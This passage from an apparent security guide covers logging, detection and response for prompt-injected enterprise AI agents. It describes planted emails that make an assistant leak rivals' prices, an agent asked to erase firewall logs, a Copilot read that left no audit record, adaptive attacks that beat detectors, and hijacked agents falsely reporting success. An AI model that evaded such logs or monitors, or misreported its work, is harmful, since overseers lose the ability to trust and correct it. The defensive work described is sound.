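Cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand describe a similar hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent has a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

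The file log may also point to the wrong party. With delegated access, an entry can show the buyer's account even if her assistant opened the file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that some employees make this worse by sharing their passwords with agents or running agents on their computers under their own accounts. The agent can then impersonate the employee, and the company may be unable to prove later which of them acted.

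### The minimum record for one session

A session is everything an AI system does from a request or other trigger, such as a new support ticket, to its last action. To reconstruct a session, an investigator needs answers to six questions.

| Question | What to save | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The employee or event that started the session, the request and the time | What the task was, and which actions fell outside it |
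| Which agent acted, and under whose authority? | The agent's own identifier and version, the model, and the account or role whose permissions it used | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
| What did it retrieve, and from where? | Each item's identifier, location, and author or sender | Where planted text came in |
| Which tools did it call? | The tool, the full arguments, the result and any approval | What the agent did or tried to do |
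| What did it write to memory? | The saved text and the session that saved it | Which instructions could affect later sessions |
| What left the network? | The destination, the content, and the computer that made the connection | What the company lost, and to whom |

The arguments are the details the model supplies with a tool call. A log entry containing only "send mail" is of little use without the recipient and the message. Saving a copy of any text from outside the company is also useful, because an attacker can edit a web page or shared document after the agent has read it.

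The software around the model has to write these records, because a hijacked model's own account of its work is unreliable. After Tenet's ghostjacking attack, for example, the agent reported the problem as solved.

Several systems record an agent's activity, so their records need a shared session identifier. The software that runs the agent creates a random identifier when the session starts, adds it to its own entries, and sends it with each tool call so that the file store and mail server can save it too. An investigator who finds one suspicious entry can then search for its identifier to find the session's other entries and put them in order. If the agent hands work to a second agent, the second agent's records should include the first session's identifier. Each saved memory needs the identifier of the session that wrote it, and later sessions should record which memories they loaded.

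Some outside services have nowhere to store the identifier. Investigators then have to match entries by account and time, which becomes unreliable when an agent runs several jobs at once.

The session record partly shows a piece of content's provenance, which is where it came from and what it influenced. It shows that the assistant had read a rival's quotation before writing to the supplier, but not whether the quotation affected the message. The labels that FIDES and CaMeL attach to content can provide more of this information. A company that already uses such labels to block tool calls would need little extra work to save them with each call.

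### One incident, two sets of records

In an invented incident, one of the pump maker's rival suppliers complains that a competitor has learned its price for seals. An investigator at the pump maker has only the file-access log, which includes these entries:

| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Buyer | Read rival A's quotation |
| 09:02 | Buyer | Read rival B's quotation |
| 09:03 | Buyer | Read rival A's contract |

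The buyer and two colleagues have opened rival A's quotation 20 times this quarter, each time with a plausible reason. Nothing in the log distinguishes these three reads from the others or shows that an assistant made them. The investigator questions all three employees and has them change their passwords. The supplier's email stays in the mailbox, and the buyer remains under suspicion.

With the full set, the investigator searches outgoing messages for rival A's price and finds one addressed to the supplier. Its session identifier leads to these records:

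| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:05 | Request | Buyer asks for a comparison of seal quotations and a reply to the supplier |
| 09:02:06 | Agent | Purchasing assistant, using the buyer's permissions |
| 09:02:09 | Retrieval | Supplier's email, from an outside sender, and both rivals' quotations |
| 09:03:01 | Tool call | Open rival A's contract |
| 09:03:15 | Memory | Save a note about what to include in future replies to this supplier |
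| 09:03:30 | Tool call | Send both rivals' prices to the supplier |
| 09:03:31 | Outbound | Mail server delivers the message |

The buyer's request for a comparison explains the quotations but not the contract or the disclosure. The investigator opens the supplier's email and finds instructions that match the later tool calls. The investigator then searches for other sessions that retrieved the email or loaded the saved note, and finds two more replies containing prices. The company now knows what the supplier received, which email and saved note to delete, and that the buyer did not leak the prices.

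Even this record shows only the order of events, not the model's reason for acting. The match between the email and the tool calls is strong evidence, but rerunning the session may not confirm it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent can act differently when given the same prompt twice.

### Separating the employee from the agent

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recommends that every authorization log identify the person, the agent and the workload separately. The workload is the running program that carries out the agent's work. Companies often let many programs share one service account, so the log can't show which of them acted. NIST likewise wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

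Recording which identity took an action doesn't show whether the action was part of the job. Bhushan cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents attempted a cyber security challenge 122 times. In ten of those attempts, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, without breaking out of the test environment. The agents already had the access they needed, so a log of identities and permissions might have shown nothing wrong. A reviewer would also need to see the task, and any limits on it, next to each action.

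Bhushan wants records of work passed between agents to trace the authority back to the person who first granted it. In the pump maker's case, this would show that the assistant acted with the buyer's permissions. It would not settle whether the buyer, the vendor, or the administrator who let the assistant send mail unattended should be held responsible for the leak.

### What Microsoft records about Copilot

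Microsoft automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Copilot or an agent built in Copilot Studio, if the company has auditing turned on. The record identifies the user, the application and any agent involved. It lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, along with each one's location, its sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it. The record can also show that a policy blocked access.

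Another field shows whether Microsoft detected an injection attack in a particular resource, which would help an investigator find attacks that the classifier recognized. The EchoLeak email got past the classifier, so the field would presumably have shown no attack, and the investigator would have had to notice the email in the list of resources.

Copilot's audit record identifies the prompt and the answer by number but doesn't contain their text. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the full answer in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox, along with a list of the files Copilot had consulted. Microsoft also offers an API for retrieving past interactions. An investigator may therefore need permission to search more than one store.

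Companies that build their own agents can record the agents' activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common field names for an agent's identifier, version and data source, and for a conversation identifier that links the records. The conventions were still in development as of April 2026, so the names could change.

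| Part of the session record | Microsoft's Copilot audit record | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | User and time; text held elsewhere | No user field; text only if switched on |
| Which agent | Identifier, name and version | Identifier, name and version |
| What it retrieved | Individual files, emails and other items | Data source; text only if switched on |
| Tool calls | Plugins, without arguments | Operations; arguments only if switched on |
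| Memory | No field listed | No standard operation listed |
| What left the network | Shows use of Bing web search | No field for the data's destination |

The Microsoft column covers the common fields in Microsoft's documentation, and particular products may record more. In the OpenTelemetry column, a "data source" can be a whole document collection or website. With the default settings, the pump maker's log might record that its agent searched the mailbox but not that it retrieved the supplier's email. To identify the email, the developer would have to turn on message recording or add a field for each retrieved item.

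A company that uses assistants from Google, Salesforce or a cloud provider can compare the assistants' logs with the same six rows. It should also test the logs. An employee can have the assistant read a harmless marked file, save a memory and send a message to a test address, then check whether each action was logged.

### The Copilot reads that went unlogged

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was running such a test for a product that relied on Copilot's audit log. Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving a record that it had read the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. It could also happen by accident. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier.

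An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without a trace. A planted instruction might have had the same effect, though neither account reports testing that. The EchoLeak email already included an instruction not to mention the email, so attackers had a reason to make such a request even if they didn't know about the log.

Copilot's behaviour had begun to change by 10 July, and Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros then asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to or citing it, and the audit record correctly listed the file. This result confirms that Microsoft fixed the reported fault, though one test can't rule out other gaps.

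Microsoft rated the fault "important" but gave it no public vulnerability number, and told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to disclose it. Customers who missed Korman's article therefore had no reason to doubt their older logs. Neither account reports that Microsoft restored the missing entries. If a Copilot log from before 18 August 2025 doesn't list a file, Copilot may still have read it.

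### What official bodies ask for

The joint guidance, which the agencies published on 1 May 2026, covers most of the session record. It advises companies to:

- log tool use and results in a form that people can read
- record what information an agent retrieved, and which tools it used to get it
- monitor prompts, memory, decisions and changes to identities or permissions
- keep unified logs of exchanges between agents
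- compare agents' reports with independent system logs.

The agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning. This may provide clues, but a model misled by an attacker's false claim can repeat it in its reasoning, so investigators should check the reasoning against the tool calls. The guidance doesn't specify which fields a session record should contain or how long to keep the records. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, but many companies already use them for riskier tasks or with sensitive data.

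In their February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues at NIST ask how agents could keep logs of their actions and intent that nobody can secretly alter, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization. They also propose tracking the provenance of prompts and data. However, the project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, which appears to include assistants like the version of Copilot targeted in the EchoLeak attack.

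In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) It calls for organisations to secure their monitoring systems and to collect and keep evidence. The document is mainly for developers who train and test powerful agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them.

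Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it excludes hijackings. But a company needs much the same evidence in both cases, because its investigators won't know at first whether an attacker was involved.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST had posted no draft of either by 20 October 2026, so companies did not yet have a detailed official checklist for agent logs.

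### Privacy, storage and the log as a target

Employees put salary disputes, medical details and unfinished deals into prompts, and the assistant may add confidential files. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that showing all this to every administrator who can read the general audit log would be a major privacy violation. That access would also give anyone who took over an administrator's account a large store of company secrets. OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default and warns developers that the text is likely to contain personal data.

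A company can reduce the risk by splitting its records between two stores. The first holds identifiers, times, tools and destinations, and the security team can search it. The second holds the text in encrypted form, and investigators can open it only for a particular case and with a second person's approval. The session identifier links the two. This slows an urgent investigation slightly, and the company still has to decide how long to keep the text.

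Detailed records can also become evidence in court. According to Office 365 IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave warns that if a log shows Copilot opened a file while answering a question, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant. An assistant may consult many files for one answer, so legal staff should help decide which records to keep.

Agents can generate very large logs because the model receives the earlier steps again at each new step. If a coding task takes 50 model calls and each adds 10 kilobytes of text, saving the whole input every time takes about 12.8 megabytes, while saving only the new text takes 0.5 megabytes. The smaller log holds the same information, provided that the software also records when it shortens or removes earlier text.

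Vendors may also charge for records. Microsoft includes Copilot logs in its standard auditing, but for AI applications from other companies it bills by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. That may be too short, since the Salesloft attackers got in about five months before they took customers' data through Drift.

The log needs at least as much protection as the files it describes, as the exposure of the chat history in McKinsey's Lilli showed. According to NIST's blog post, keys and tokens often end up unprotected in logs. Logging software should remove them before it saves anything, because a thief who finds them in the log may be able to use them without hijacking the agent.

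An attacker may also want to erase evidence. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it. The software around the agent can send log entries to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

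A full record also contains the attacker's planted text, and that text could hijack any AI agent that an analyst asks to summarize the log, as in ghostjacking. An agent used for this should not be able to change systems or send data out.

### Agents the security team doesn't know about

A company can't collect session records from an agent it doesn't know it has. Tech News Vision's *Invisible AI Agents Creating New Enterprise Security Risks* (2026) covers a report by the security company Reco, which says most agents now reading inboxes and moving records between applications arrived without a security review. Employees approved them one at a time on consent pages, and the agents kept their access. Reco has a commercial interest because it sells software for monitoring such applications. But Drift and BluePhishing show how much access a company can grant this way.

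An inventory should list each agent's owner, purpose, permissions, tools and data sources, and where its logs go. Security teams can begin with records they already have:

- permissions that employees have granted to outside applications
- non-human identities in the company's directory
- MCP servers and skills on employees' computers
- bills and keys for AI services
- web traffic to AI applications that the company hasn't approved.

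Each source is incomplete. A directory won't list an agent that uses an employee's password, for example, and a bill won't show a free service or an agent that an existing supplier has added to its product.

The joint guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. This works when an agent presents its own identity. If an employee runs an agent on a laptop under their own account, the file store receives only the employee's identity, so it can't identify the agent and refuse it access. NIST's blog post acknowledges that local agents are hard to manage centrally and suggests running them in tightly controlled containers that limit what they can reach.

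Employees will hide fewer agents if registration is easy. An employee may connect an agent without approval if approval takes six weeks, but has little reason to do so if they can get a registered one the same day, with logging already set up.

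## Detecting a hijacked AI system and responding

A session record lets an investigator reconstruct a leak after somebody complains. To catch the leak sooner, software has to pick the hijacked session out of thousands of ordinary ones. Defenders can use four main kinds of detection, which examine different parts of a session.

| Method | What it examines | What sets it off | What it catches best | Usual false alarms |
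|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Text the agent is about to read | Wording that resembles a planted instruction | Copied or crude attacks | Short status messages, pages full of buttons and help text |
| Sequence rule | Order of events in the session | Outside text, then a sensitive read, then an outbound request | Theft through the agent's own tools, whatever the wording | Honest jobs with the same steps |
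| Behaviour monitor | The agent's actions, compared with its history or the user's request | An action that is unusual or that nobody asked for | Actions the task doesn't explain | New tools, new kinds of work, vague requests |
| Decoy | Access to a fake document or key | Any use of it | An attacker hunting for secrets | Searches and honest agents that pick it up |

### Classifiers on incoming content

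A classifier gives each email, web page or tool result a score, and the company chooses the threshold score that sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. No model was involved, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then ran the calls again with planted instructions to produce the attacks. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. The three benchmark columns show the share of attacks that each classifier caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items.

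| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The PIGuard classifier ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu attributes the difference to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA items. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attacks in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, and it caught these attacks no more often than ones it had never seen. The Horizon-Labs classifier had trained on text laid out like tool results. A company should therefore test a classifier on its own agents' tool results before relying on a published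 score.

Many false alarms come from routine text. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Even a 1% false alarm rate per item adds up, because an agent reads many items in one session. If it reads 20 and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless sessions will contain a false alarm.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 general and specialized models on 18,350 web pages. Half the pages contained planted instructions, most of them copied from real websites. When the models read the pages as HTML, the code behind a web page, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged 14.3% of the harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%. Like business mail, ordinary web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text.

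The researchers also trained a small detector that caught about 98% of the attacks and flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages. Its training and test pages came from the same collection, so Liu's results are a reason to doubt that it would do as well elsewhere. The collection also leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept a real page only if a group of AI models agreed that it contained an attack.

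### Rules on sequences

A sequence rule checks the order of an agent's actions, so it doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. The simplest version fires when an agent reads outside text, opens a sensitive file and then sends something out. It would have caught the supplier's theft from the pump maker, but it would also fire whenever the buyer's assistant compared quotations and answered a supplier for legitimate reasons. Labels from information-flow control could narrow the rule to messages that draw on the sensitive file, though a company with such labels could block those messages instead.

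Rules that flag a sequence of actions work better when the last action is rare. In legitimate use, an AI system rarely reads a log of blocked web requests and then changes domain settings, as it does in ghostjacking, so a rule that flags this sequence would seldom raise a false alarm. The rule also has to track saved memories, which can carry an attacker's text from one session to the next.

Published results for automated versions vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes TraceAegis, which checks sessions against learned templates. It scored above 0.94 out of 1 on a combined measure of detection and alert accuracy, but needs templates for each scenario. Another system, trained on 35,000 synthetic sessions, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

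### Departures from normal behaviour or from the request

A behaviour monitor can compare an agent's actions with its past sessions or with what the user asked for. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested both approaches in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained some detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions. They also ran Meta's AlignmentCheck, in which a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and judges whether each action serves the request. AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results, so planted text reaches it only if the agent copies the text into an action.

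| Detector | Test sessions | Hijacked sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| Neural network that also reads the order of calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
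| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |

The trained detectors performed poorly when the tools or dataset changed. The researchers hid tool names to imitate an agent that had received new tools. With every name hidden, the statistical model flagged 65.7% of harmless sessions and the neural network flagged 73.7%. A different training method kept the network's rate at or below 7%. But none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift could distinguish hijacked from harmless sessions in AgentDojo better than chance. AlignmentCheck worked on both datasets without being trained on either, although Meta may have refined it with AgentDojo in mind.

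Anthropic uses a similar check in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow an action that would otherwise need the developer's approval. According to company figures relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. None of these test sets consists of real hijackings. The 0.4% is a rate per call, so the share of sessions with at least one false alarm would be higher.

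### Decoy documents and keys

A decoy is a fake document, key or service that no legitimate task should need. The most useful kind for many companies is a canary credential, a fake key that raises an alarm when somebody tries to use it.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against attacking AI agents in a small laboratory system. In a first trial, the system had a debug page that leaked a real key, with decoys placed elsewhere. The agent ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model under three conditions:

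| Debug page | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions in which the attacker was cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft. The decoy added detection but no measurable protection. Its placement mattered, since the agents took it when it replaced what they were looking for.

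In another trial, an honest agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debug page, used the canary key instead and lost its access. Decoy documents create a similar problem with company assistants. If the pump maker puts a fake seal quotation in its purchasing folder, the buyer's assistant will retrieve it during an ordinary comparison and may recommend the fake supplier. An alarm that goes off when an agent uses a fake key, or when a decoy's contents appear in an outgoing message, would cause less trouble than one that goes off at every read.

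These experiments used attackers' own agents, which search for a way in. A hijacked assistant that goes straight to three price lists may never encounter a decoy. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified fake services, known as honeypots, in 97% of cases when it had clues to look for and 19% when it didn't.

### How detection holds up when attackers adapt

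Most of these measurements use fixed attacks, so they show how well a detector catches someone reusing an old attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard, and that combining detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers had more feedback than an outsider emailing a company would normally get, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a company should expect.

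Chen and colleagues measured the same effect on agents instead of detectors. The original planted instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent, and the adapted versions succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. Adapted attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks.

Behaviour monitors have a similar weakness. When Abbasi and colleagues made a simple change to the planted text, the statistical model's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the neural network detected none of the altered attacks. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether these attacks would still hijack an agent.

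### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a large company runs 200,000 AI sessions a day and two of them are hijacked. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the true rate. A detector that catches 95% of hijackings and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions produces:

- 2 × 95% = 1.9 true alerts
- 199,998 × 0.5% = about 1,000 false alerts.

An analyst who opens one of these alerts has about a 0.2% chance of finding an attack. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 167 hours a day, or the full working time of about 21 people. Now suppose that the company combines several signals, so that the system catches only 80% of hijackings but wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless sessions:

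- 2 × 80% = 1.6 true alerts
- 199,998 × 0.001% = about 2 false alerts.

Nearly half of the alerts are now real, and one person can check them all in under an hour. The company flags 0.3 fewer attacks a day than it did with the first system, but those extra alerts were of little use if nobody had time to find them among 1,000 false ones.

Even the first detector is better than most in the published tests. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that their statistical model would produce 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked. Hijackings at the illustrative company are 2,000 times rarer than in that calculation. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai report catching 96% of simulated attacks with 5% false alarms, which would mean 10,000 false alerts a day at the company.

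A false-alarm rate of 0.001% is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Liu's AgentDojo test had only 339 harmless tool results. The example company generates enough sessions in two days, so it can measure the rate on its own traffic before it relies on the alerts.

Each day, CrowdStrike's hunting team analyses seven trillion events, which produce 14 million leads, according to the company's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). The team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. Software does most of the sorting because people could not review that many leads.

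AI agents are adding to security teams' workload. CrowdStrike's blog and press release differ on whether agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do or whether leads from agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads from people. The full report's wording better fits the first reading, and Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026. On either reading, a security team that keeps the same rules will have more agent activity to check, much of it harmless.

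### When combining signals helps

The combined figures in the example could come from requiring two detectors to agree. If the first catches 95% with 0.5% false alarms, the second catches 84% with 0.2%, and their results are independent, then:

- both catch 95% × 84% = about 80% of hijackings
- both wrongly flag 0.5% × 0.2% = 0.001% of harmless sessions.

The second calculation fails if the same harmless sessions trigger both detectors. If the second detector also fires on a fifth of the first one's false alarms, the combined false alarm rate is 0.1%, and the company gets 200 false alerts a day instead of two. This can easily happen when people's work changes. During a yearly review of suppliers, the pump maker's agents might read mail from new senders, open files they rarely use and send more messages than normal. These changes could set off both a sequence rule and a behaviour monitor.

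Two models that answer the same question are likely to share mistakes. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama and Claude, their flags had an agreement score of 0.69, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Some of that agreement came from correctly flagging real attacks, so the score doesn't measure shared errors alone.

Signals based on different evidence should be more independent. An odd sentence in an email, a contract the request didn't call for and an attempt to use a canary key share few innocent causes. Separate checks can help even when they use the same model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model that followed a planted instruction during a task had flagged the same page 74% of the time when asked only to look for attacks.

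Claude Code's auto mode shows the tradeoff in combining checks. According to figures gu-log relays, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of tool calls. The full system reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Raising an alert when either detector fires would instead catch more attacks but combine most of the two detectors' false alarms.

### What to do after a confirmed hijacking

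Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the papers it reviewed, of which only 14 corrected damage after an attack and two dealt with recovery. The steps below draw on published checklists and on how the known attacks work, but there is little evidence about how well such a response works in practice.

1. Stop the agent, including its background programs, queued jobs and automatic forwarding. The stop button alone may not do this, as PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork showed. Responders should pause the sandbox and copy it, because deleting it destroys evidence.
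2. Revoke the agent's tokens and the permission that lets its software obtain new ones. They should also replace any key that the agent could read, and cut off other agents to which it passed access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent whose session has ended may keep its registration and trusted connections, so a malicious agent's identity has to be deleted altogether.
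3. Preserve the session record before anything overwrites it. *SoK* recommends keeping the logs, the conversation, the retrieved material and a copy of the agent's memory.
4. Find and remove the planted content everywhere. At the pump maker, this means the supplier's email, any forwarded copies and any document into which an assistant copied the instructions. Searching for the exact words may miss altered copies, so investigators should also check everything written by sessions that retrieved the email. They need to clear it from search indexes too, and keep one copy as evidence where no agent can retrieve it.
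5. Clear the affected memory, and compare skills and standing instructions with trusted copies. If each saved memory carries a session identifier, the company can delete the suspect ones and keep the rest.
6. Trace what left, using the outbound records. The pump maker can then warn the rivals whose prices leaked and find out whether the law requires it to notify anyone else.

The first two steps should take minutes, and responders can do them before they know how the attacker got in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that replacing the model does not end an incident, because the attacker's instructions may still be in memory, a skill or a search index. It recommends rebuilding these from protected sources and keeping backups where ordinary agents can't change or delete them.

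Marking a bad memory as revoked may not stop an agent from acting on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory systems still returned revoked entries. These entries could steer an agent towards a dangerous action, and the agent's notes could then lead a second agent to repeat the action without seeing the original entry. Blocking revoked entries as they were read from memory contained the problem, but a guard on the agents' tools did not reliably contain it.

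Before restarting the agent, the company should remove any access that made the theft possible, add the attack to its regular tests, and run that test several times.

### How this differs from a stolen password

| Question | Stolen password | Hijacked AI system |
|---|---|---|
| How do responders cut off access? | Change the password, end all sessions and remove devices the thief registered | Stop the agent and revoke its tokens and permissions |
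| What could let the attacker back in? | A registered device, a mail-forwarding rule or an approved application | Planted content, a saved memory or an altered skill |
| How do they separate the attacker's actions from the employee's? | By device, address and time of login | By comparing each action with the request and with what the agent had read |
| Which other accounts should they check? | Those the thief logged in to or could reset | Those of everyone whose assistant retrieved the same content |

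A team investigating a hijacked assistant should also look for stolen credentials, since the agent may have revealed a key. Likewise, a thief with a stolen password may have altered the employee's skills, as in the demonstration Heil described. In either case, responders may need both columns.

### When to block automatically

An analyst will often be too slow to prevent the loss. In the invented incident at the pump maker, the assistant sent the prices 81 seconds after it retrieved the supplier's email. Automatic blocking can act in time. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the attacker's login triggered a decoy alert, and the system refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login. An honest client completed all 100 of its requests.

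The right response depends on what a false alarm would interrupt. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of sessions, its alerts don't justify sending an analyst 1,000 cases a day, but they could justify holding an outgoing message until the employee confirms the recipient. An employee who starts ten sessions a day would get an unnecessary request about once every 20 working days. Stopping the agent and revoking its tokens requires stronger evidence, such as several independent signals or an attempt to use a canary key.

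Automatic blocks should be narrow and easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's system cut off only one client for 15 minutes, which limited the harm when a benign agent triggered a decoy. If a company shuts down an assistant whenever a classifier flags an email, anyone who can email the assistant can disable it by sending a suspicious message. Withholding only the flagged email would avoid that.

The company also needs a plan for repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode goes back to asking the developer for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers, but the comparison was with an average user clicking through approval prompts, who may not be paying much attention. If an agent runs overnight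 with nobody to ask, the safer choice after repeated blocks is to pause the job until morning.
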